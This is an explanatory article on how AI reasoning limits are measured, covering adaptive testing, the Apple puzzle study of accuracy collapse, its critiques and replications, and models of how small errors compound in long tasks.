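Ten adaptive items did almost as well as 500 random ones. More than half of that improvement came from the scoring, since ten random items scored with item response theory had a rank error of 14.1. The smaller jumps came mostly from choosing the items well. Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

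The number of items needed varies. In a test that stopped at a fixed precision, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stops testing as soon as it can tell the models apart, and it used 32% fewer items than adaptive tests of fixed length.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) extended the method of Hofmann and colleagues to six safety benchmarks. Wherever a short test could closely reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of ten new models, it needed at least 80% fewer responses, and 99.9% fewer in the best case. These savings apply to rankings. A few answers may be enough to rank ten very different models and still leave each model's failure point uncertain.

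The savings also depend on the earlier results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that adaptive tests typically need items with known difficulties, which a new benchmark may not have. Hofmann and colleagues explain that even on an established benchmark, the items that none of the 102 models solved get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all of them will soon reach those items, which the test can't rank by difficulty. The method is therefore least precise for the strongest models, whose limits are also the least known.

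Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, make new items when a model falls outside the range of the existing ones. A search program combines simple requests with complications, such as extra constraints on the answer, until the model passes about half the time. Nine reference models then attempt the new items, 40 times each, so that the items can be placed on the old scale. If the model being tested is far stronger than all nine, they will probably fail almost every attempt, which leaves little information for placing the items.

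Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that testing in rounds takes longer because each choice has to wait for the previous answer. Different models also get different items, which makes direct comparison harder and loses the advantage of matched questions. Telling apart models of nearly equal ability may still take almost the whole benchmark.

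With a generated puzzle, a tester can avoid most of these problems by working in two batches. In the example with twelve difficulties, the first batch could have two items at each difficulty, and the second could have 24 items at each of the four difficulties where success seems to be falling. If the first batch identifies the right region, the same total of 120 items gives a margin of about ±0.4 levels instead of ±0.6, and the tester has to wait for results only once between batches.

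## What happened when puzzles were made larger step by step?

When a program can generate a puzzle at any size, testers can increase the size one step at a time to find where a model begins to fail. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles, enlarging each until every model they tested failed. They added replies to their critics in a revised version that November.

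"The Illusion of Thinking" reported that the accuracy of reasoning models falls to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and that the models write less reasoning as puzzles approach that size. The fall in accuracy has held up well for the Tower of Hanoi, at least for models from 2025, but badly for River Crossing, where the largest puzzles had no solution and models solved some very large ones easily in a later test.

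### The four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because scores on mathematics tests were hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME problems than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better, so the models may have been trained on the 2024 problems. The researchers could make a puzzle larger or smaller while keeping its rules the same.

One of the four was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, *n* red checkers stand at the left of a row and *n* blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them, and the two colours have to swap places. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward over one checker of the other colour. It can never move back. With one checker of each colour, the solution takes three moves:

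```
R _ B    start
_ R B    red slides
B R _    blue jumps
B _ R    red slides
```

In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs and three in larger ones. Two pairs need five crossings. One pair crosses, and its agent brings the boat back. Then both agents cross, the other pair's agent returns, and that pair crosses together.

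Blocks World starts with lettered blocks in two stacks and space for a third. The model must rearrange them into one stack in a given order, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack.

The table gives the approximate sizes at which the main reasoning models of the study had stopped solving each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Size setting | Fewest moves | Accuracy near zero from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | *n* disks | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
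| Checker Jumping | *n* checkers of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | *n* pairs | grows roughly in line with *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | *n* blocks | grows roughly in line with *n* | 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched on to the same model with it switched off, and DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason at length. They also tested two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A program then replayed the moves in every answer. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest.

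The smallest puzzles were easier than they look, because the prompts illustrated the answer format with real solutions. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained a complete solution for three disks, and the River Crossing prompt contained one for two pairs. One published transcript still shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet getting the two-pair puzzle wrong. It rejected several legal positions as violations of the rule, then settled on a plan that left an actor with the wrong agent. The solution takes only five crossings, so its length is very unlikely to have caused the failure.

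### Three ranges of size

On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models scored higher. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero, so reasoning had only moved the failure point to a larger size.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning, roughly in proportion to puzzle size. Surprisingly, they began to write less near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most replies were well below the length limit. This drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

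Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and checked each one. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the correct solution tended to come late, after several wrong ones. On the largest puzzles, no correct solution appeared. For the Tower of Hanoi, easy puzzles had one to four disks, medium puzzles had five to seven, and the largest had eight or more.

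In another experiment, the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt. Following a method should take less work than finding one, yet the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is fairly good evidence that carrying out the moves was the hard part, because the algorithm determines every move. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping, where the algorithm tries possible moves and backs up after a dead end, so the model still had to search for the solution.

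### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple study in the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's first objection is that a model can't list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi within its token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the list takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a model with a 64,000-token limit can't write out a 13-disk solution, however well it understands the puzzle. The revised Apple study leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

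The collapse came much earlier, though. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens for the final list, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models were cutting long answers short, quoting as evidence a model that broke off its list with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models went wrong long before length could matter. With eight disks, the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255, though the paper elsewhere gives about move 50. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it usually came within the first hundred or so. A model that makes an illegal move that early has neither run out of space nor just abbreviated a correct list.

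This reply seems convincing for eight disks. It is less convincing about how often models stopped early, because the researchers filtered out answers that didn't follow the requested format, which may have included some unfinished lists. The filter may also explain why DeepSeek-R1's reported success rate with eight disks is 18.2%, which is impossible with 25 attempts but matches four successes in 22.

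A related objection is that models fail because they choose words partly at random, and a long answer offers many chances for an unlucky choice. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. The model failed completely at eight disks, one disk earlier than with normal randomness. The change was much larger in Blocks World, where the model failed with four blocks at temperature 0 but normally solved puzzles of that size 44.1% of the time.

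Randomness in the choice of words therefore can't be the main cause. But temperature 0 makes a model give the same answer every time, as Miller's true-or-false example showed, without making that answer more likely to be right. The test doesn't rule out that many small errors add up over a long solution, which is how *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the Tower of Hanoi results.

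### Crossings that nobody could make

Lawsen's second objection identified a clear mistake in the original study, which included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, so every model scored zero on them.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general rule for how many pairs can cross. At most three pairs can cross with a boat that holds two people, and at most five with a boat that holds three. If the boat holds four or more, any number of pairs can cross.

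An impossible puzzle and an extremely hard one produce the same test results, so testers have to check beforehand that each puzzle can be solved. That would have been easy here, because there are only 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 ways to place six pairs and a boat on two banks, and a short program could search all of them for a solution.

In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues drop the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that these would need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they don't call them unsolvable. They also point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings.

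That answer works for the models tested, which began to fail before the puzzles became impossible. It doesn't completely fix the design, because the size of the boat changes between levels as well as the number of pairs. The boat grows from two places to three when the puzzle goes from three pairs to four.

Blocks World had a smaller flaw. Lawsen noted that the prompt specified the *minimum* sequence of moves, while the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general than finding a reasonably short one, so a model that followed the prompt was attempting a harder task than the one the researchers scored. The prompt in the revised version requires only a sequence of moves.

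### Writing the program instead

A language model can also solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program that prints the moves. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for such a program for 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the models answered in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen describes their accuracy as very high but acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

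Critics ask why the models couldn't run a program or use other tools. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, not just whether a model gets the right result. They compare the test to an exam in which students integrate by hand, even though software could do it instantly. Solutions to these puzzles are also well known, so a model has probably seen the standard program many times in training.

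Asking a model for a program that solves the puzzle tests whether it can state a method that works at every size, while asking for the full list of moves tests whether it can carry out that method in writing without a mistake. A model that writes the program from memory has not shown that it can work out an unfamiliar puzzle, but one that loses track after 40 moves may still be able to give a correct method. The program test matters more to someone who plans to let the model run code.

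### The replication

In 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two most disputed tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the model had reached, so no single reply had to be long.

The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence that the length of the reply was not the main obstacle, although the whole solution still had to be free of errors. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and could see each other's moves. They did worse, running into trouble from four disks upwards. In most trials they made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

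A model working alone used fewer reasoning tokens per request once the puzzle was too large for it, as in the Apple study, but two copies taking turns kept writing at length even on puzzles they never solved. A model can therefore pass its failure point without reasoning less, so a tester who looks for a drop in reasoning could miss that point.

The River Crossing results differed greatly from Apple's. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, with boats for two, three or four people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the largest one, with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had failed with three pairs. The hardest puzzles, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, took the most tokens and had the lowest success rates.

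Even 100 pairs can be easy to move with a boat that holds four. Two pairs cross and one brings the boat back, so each round trip moves one pair for good. After 98 round trips and a last crossing, 197 crossings in all, everyone is on the far bank. Actors always stay with their own agents, so the rule about agents is never broken. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so some pairs have to split up, and the model must then check who is left with whom after every crossing.

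### Size is not difficulty

The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty in the river-crossing puzzle. With a four-person boat, a tester who added pairs would have found no failure point up to 100 pairs. With a three-person boat, the tester would have found trouble at four and five pairs, and every puzzle with more pairs would have been impossible to solve.

The number of moves a puzzle takes doesn't reliably predict difficulty across different kinds of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing puzzles that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so few appeared in the models' training data. Lawsen points instead to the choice at each step, which is trivial in the Tower of Hanoi once the solver knows the method. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think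 the hardest crossings are those with very few valid solutions.

None of them tested these explanations directly, but familiarity and tight constraints probably both play a part. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not struggle with three pairs and a boat for two, even though solutions are scarce at that size and one more pair makes the puzzle impossible. This is the classic version of the puzzle, and the model may well have learned it.

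Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution longer without making each move harder. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found that the rate at which several models got a single move wrong stayed about the same as disks were added. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

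Their method gives each request a single move to make. The prompt contains the solution strategy and the current position, and software passes the new position on to the next request. For every move, the software keeps collecting answers until one leads all the others by three votes. It throws out answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that a wrong move wins with a required lead of *k* votes is

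1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup>)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, mistakes are independent, and a move needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, a wrong move is chosen in about one decision in a billion. The chance of any mistake in the 20-disk puzzle is then about one in a thousand.

This is consistent with the collapse at eight disks, because here software did the bookkeeping and the model didn't have to find the strategy. But it does mean that the eight-disk figure is specific to a particular test setup.

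Voting works much less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping in March 2026, again with the strategy in the prompt and no tools. They used the model's low reasoning setting and ran it 50 times at each puzzle size.

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest moves | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
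| One move per request | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| One move per request, with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Voting plus looking ahead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With voting, the model solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15. If the failure point is defined as the first size at which a model solves fewer than half the puzzles, this model's was 13, even though it solved every puzzle at size 14. Not all models did better on even sizes. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 100% of puzzles at size 14, 94% at 15 and none at 16.

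Pushkin and Abbé traced the failures to a few positions where a model is wrong more often than right. In the examples they print for GPT-5.2, the model usually picks a legal move but then adds an extra blue checker to a long run of identical Bs when it writes the new row. OpenAI's o4-mini tends to drop a red checker. The hard positions differ from model to model, and a larger puzzle can contain fewer of them.

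The last row of the table comes from a method that also has the model predict the next eight moves when its answers disagree. The software then combines predictions that started from neighbouring positions. A model that gets a position wrong when it starts there often gets it right when it starts a move or two earlier.

These results suggest that Checker Jumping partly measures how well a model copies long runs of the same letter. Pushkin and Abbé propose giving each checker its own number, which might remove the problem, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, the failure point would move even though the puzzle and its solution stayed the same.

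### Nine puzzles and newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, published a wider test in April 2026. They kept three of Apple's puzzles, leaving out Blocks World, and added six others:

- Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of logical conditions holds)
- letter arithmetic, in which each letter stands for a digit
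- colouring a network so that neighbouring points differ
- measuring an exact amount of water with two jugs
- Sudoku
- Rubik's Cube

The researchers sorted each puzzle into difficulty levels, usually five or six, and tested six models: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen Plus. They located the collapse where accuracy fell most steeply, which was between levels 3 and 4 on average across all puzzles and models.

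| Puzzle | How far the models got |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All solved levels 1 and 2; all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at level 4 |
| Water jugs | All solved levels 1 to 3; only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability | All solved levels 1 and 2; GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6 |
| Checker Jumping | Several collapsed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
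| River Crossing | Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable beyond the first level |
| Rubik's Cube | All solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solved level 1; none solved a higher level |

GPT-5 Pro passed the most tests, about 80%, but DeepSeek V3.2 got further on the Tower of Hanoi and Rubik's Cube. Where a model starts to fail on one puzzle is therefore a poor guide to where it will fail on another.

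The levels are less informative than Apple's puzzle sizes. Four models failed a level 1 Sudoku but could all manage a level 3 Rubik's Cube, although Utsho and colleagues describe the levels as comparable across puzzles. They also define level 5 in advance as "beyond typical LRM capacity" (an LRM is a large reasoning model), with abrupt collapses common. If they chose the level 5 puzzles to be too hard, a steep fall in performance before level 5 partly results from that choice. They don't report how many attempts each model made at a level, so readers can't calculate error bars.

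The study uses "collapse" for both the steepest fall in accuracy and a single reply that is incomplete or that the checking program can't read. Nearly half of Kimi K2's results were collapses in the second sense, compared with almost none of GPT-5 Pro's. Some of these replies may have contained good reasoning that was formatted incorrectly, so Kimi K2's low scores could partly reflect the output rules.

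The published checking program for Checker Jumping would accept some illegal solutions, because it makes sure that a jump passes over an occupied cell but not that the checker there is of the other colour.

The most useful part of Utsho and colleagues' study may be its description of three kinds of error. In long puzzles, a model loses track of the position and, for example, moves a disk that isn't on top of its stack. In puzzles with many interlocking conditions, it can state the rules correctly and still put the same digit twice in a Sudoku row. In River Crossing and Checker Jumping, it makes a move that breaks the safety rule or leads to a dead end a few moves later. They report that longer reasoning didn't reliably prevent any of these errors. They don't count how often each kind occurs, so the list shows what to look for in a failed answer but not which weakness matters most.

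Their ranking of the puzzles is harder to accept. They name Rubik's Cube among the puzzles where models often collapse earliest, but all six models solved its first three levels and one solved level 6.

Utsho and colleagues don't give the number of disks at each Tower of Hanoi level, so their scale can't be linked to Apple's, even though both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro reached a higher level than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but readers can't tell whether it solved nine disks or only seven.

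## Does a sudden fall in accuracy mean that an ability has run out?

A sharp drop in accuracy can look like the point where a model stops reasoning. In their study of nine puzzles, Utsho and colleagues argue for this reading, which has three steps:

1. A system that really reasons gets worse gradually as problems grow.
2. These models get worse abruptly.
3. Therefore, these models don't really reason and probably rely on matching familiar patterns.

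Shojaee and colleagues take the collapse in accuracy on their puzzles as a sign of a basic limit on how far the models' thinking scales.

The second premise is true of many puzzles, but the first is false. Utsho and colleagues themselves explain why when they describe the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, they write, its chance of solving the puzzle is roughly *p* raised to the number of moves, which leads to a sharp collapse. This holds however the model produces its moves. A gradual decline wouldn't prove much either, since a model that had memorised a smaller share of the problems at each larger size would also decline gradually.

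### Small slips in a long answer

Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it never repairs one.

| Disks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Whole solution correct | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

Between 8 and 12 disks, success falls from 77% to 2%, although the model is just as accurate on each move. The fall is steep because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. The same results form a smooth curve with no sudden drop when plotted against the number of moves. Each further 100 moves lowers the success rate by about a tenth of its value.

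Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. That length rises to 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first model would usually solve puzzles with six disks, the second nine and the third twelve. The three would look almost equally good on a test of single moves.

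### What exact match does to the curve

The cliff also depends on the scoring. Here are three ways to score the imaginary model with 99.9% accuracy per move:

| Disks | Whole solution correct | Average share completed before the first mistake | Single moves correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 36% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 2% | 24% | 99.9% |

The first column shows exact-match scores. The second shows scores with partial credit for progress, which fall more gradually. For the third, a tester would judge each move from the position the model had reached, and would see no decline.

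Researchers have also debated this effect in cases where the task stays fixed and the model grows, so accuracy rises instead of falling. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, often with a sudden jump in performance between them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in accuracy came mostly from how answers were scored. For example, if accuracy per digit on a sum with a five-digit answer rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a breakthrough. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

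"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in accuracy come from the scoring method, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, scores on the longer answers jumped at the largest models. When the same outputs were scored by the number of symbols that had to be changed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice answers.

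*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) reports the same pattern in trained models. Scores jumped on items where several fields all had to be right, and rose gradually on items with one field.

### Did the jumps disappear?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* shows three BIG-Bench tasks where performance jumped under every available metric, including those that give partial credit.

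A smooth metric can also hide a real change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, one of the continuous measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer, and lower is better. It can improve even when the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not. On four-option items, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives every option 25% averages 0.75.

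Repeated training provides stronger evidence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. The runs still split into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on each answer's worst-predicted symbol.

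Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small language models during training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the correct next symbol stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. A scoring rule can't explain this jump, because the probability is continuous. The researchers recovered most of the gain by copying attention patterns (the weights a model puts on earlier parts of the text) from just after the jump into the version from just before it.

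Exact-match scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, but models also learn some things suddenly. These experiments mostly used small models and followed abilities as they appeared in training, so they provide little evidence about how a fully trained model fails as a puzzle gets larger. They do suggest checking whether the model's performance still falls suddenly when it is scored with a finer measure.

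### When mistakes are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false but close enough to the truth to reproduce the general pattern. It is often too inaccurate for long puzzles.

In the Apple results, the first mistake with eight disks typically came at about move 40. If half of all attempts had failed by then and the error rate were constant, the model would make a mistake on 1.7% of moves and would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. The model therefore seems to make more mistakes in the first 31 moves of a large puzzle than in the 31 moves of a small one, which a constant error rate can't explain.

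*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems with 1 to 12 steps, each depending on the last. GPT-4o mini scored 100% up to four steps and 0% from five onwards. The paper attributes such failures to errors that multiply from step to step, and gives 5% per step as an example. At that rate a model would still solve 54% of the twelve-step problems, but all seven models scored zero on them. Other models' scores of 25% and 50% suggest that there may have been as few as four problems at each length. Even so, no constant error rate per step gives more than about a 1% chance of solving all four problems at one length and none at the next.

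Accuracy may fall suddenly because models reason less about each part of a longer task. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined separate tasks in one prompt and found that models used fewer reasoning tokens per task than when they did the tasks alone. Accuracy fell most on tasks that needed long reasoning. Models might also reason less about each move of a large puzzle, which would fit the shorter reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues saw near the collapse, but nobody has tested this.

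Another cause is the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no knowledge from training. The prompt lists common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

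The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that point, so for them the length of the text wasn't the problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This effect is therefore a doubtful explanation for the Apple results, where reasoning models collapsed too. But the cases differ because the Apple models wrote all their moves in one reply.

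Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long, simple tasks are failures to execute a plan rather than to reason. They argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves. This argument is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi but less so for River Crossing, where the models had no simple rule to follow and failed on puzzles with only 11 crossings.

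### Noise that builds up to a limit

*A model of errors in transformers*, which Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a formula for this kind of collapse in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The formula covers repetitive tasks where only a few symbols matter at each step. In long addition, these are one digit from each number and the carry.

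Raju and Netrapalli suppose that a model's attention also puts a little weight on symbols that don't matter. The resulting errors add up over the length of the task, but the model still writes the right symbol until their total crosses a limit. Errors at different steps are related because they come from the same slightly faulty attention, and Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula for independent mistakes fitted their data poorly.

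Their own formula for accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *r* measures the noise, and *q* is roughly the number of different directions in which an error can go. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version, an integral that stops at the second value in the brackets. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

*a* = 1 − e<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>

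The next table uses *r* = 0.0001 and compares the result with that of independent mistakes at a rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a limit | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Independent mistakes | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

With a limit, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, so the fall looks much more like an ability running out. Only the amount of accumulated noise in the model changes between lengths 50 and 200.

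The curve flattens at large lengths. When *y* is small, 1 − e<sup>−*y*</sup> is close to *y*, so accuracy is close to 1/(*rc*²), and doubling the length cuts it to about a quarter. For other values of *q*, accuracy falls roughly in proportion to *c*<sup>−*q*</sup>. (The paper's main text gives twice this exponent, but its formula and appendix agree with the smaller one.) Independent mistakes eventually reduce accuracy faster than this, because every added step multiplies accuracy by the same factor.

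Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing lists, multiplication and binary addition, and the formula fitted nearly all of them well. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked the models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle, scrambled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and supplied a rule that determines every move. Accuracy still collapsed, falling to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 for Flash and 37 for DeepSeek-R1, according to the fitted values.

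The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The paper suggests that the model may switch between methods of adding as the numbers get longer. When the model had to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its results fitted the curve.

These tests are good evidence that accuracy can collapse when there is nothing left to work out, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of decline, and the fit was equally good with an error that grows with the square root of the length instead of the length itself. The meaning of *q* is also uncertain. On a single task, a chain of multiplications and additions, *q* was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0 for Pro, although all three were choosing from the same few numbers.

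A change of prompt more directly supports the theory that stray attention causes the errors. If the theory is right, labelling each digit with its place should help, so the researchers had Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, in which each digit is paired with its own power of *x*. According to the fitted curves, this raised the 50% point for multiplying by a four-digit number from about 8 digits to about 17. With the new prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary one. However, the new prompt also gave Flash a different method of multiplying, which may explain some of the improvement.

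### A few hard moves

Both formulas assume that every step of a long task is equally hard, but in some puzzles a few moves cause most of the failures. Suppose a model attempts a 255-move puzzle and always gets 254 moves right and the same one wrong. Its accuracy per move is 99.6%. It never solves the puzzle, although a model that made independent mistakes at that rate would solve it 37% of the time.

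The hard positions that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping are a milder version of this. The Tower of Hanoi had no such positions for o4-mini, whose error rate on any move was at most 8% with up to 12 disks.

o4-mini also made different kinds of mistakes in the two puzzles, mostly choosing the wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi and mostly miscopying the row in Checker Jumping. A tester who looked only at the drops in accuracy would miss this difference.

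Pushkin and Abbé also compared three ways of having a model solve a puzzle: writing the whole solution in one reply, writing as many moves as it chose before restarting from the position it had reached, and writing one move per request. One move per request generally worked best, so handling each move separately seems to protect a model from problems that build up. But a model given only the current position can't detect an earlier wrong move. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could write several moves before each restart.

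With 15 checkers of each colour, starting one move earlier raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on its hardest move from 50% to 74%, and two moves earlier raised it to 100%. This makes it hard to say the model lacked the ability to make that move.

### Telling the causes apart

A tester needs more than the success curve to find out why accuracy fell. Four further observations help, and different causes should produce different results:

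| | Independent slips | Trouble that builds up | A few hard steps | No working method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | Constant | Falls along the way | High except in certain places | Low where the method is needed |
| First error | Equally likely at each step reached | Tends to come late | In the same places each time | Usually early |
| After someone corrects an error | Back to normal | Still worse if the old errors stay in view | Normal until the next hard step | Soon fails again |
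| Splitting the task into single steps | Helps only with checks or votes | Helps | Hard steps remain | Doesn't help unless the split supplies the method |

A real failure can have more than one of these causes. For the Tower of Hanoi, the last row is the most informative, because GPT-4.1 mini solved the 20-disk puzzle without error when it made one move at a time. This showed that a model could carry out the method when the prompt supplied it.

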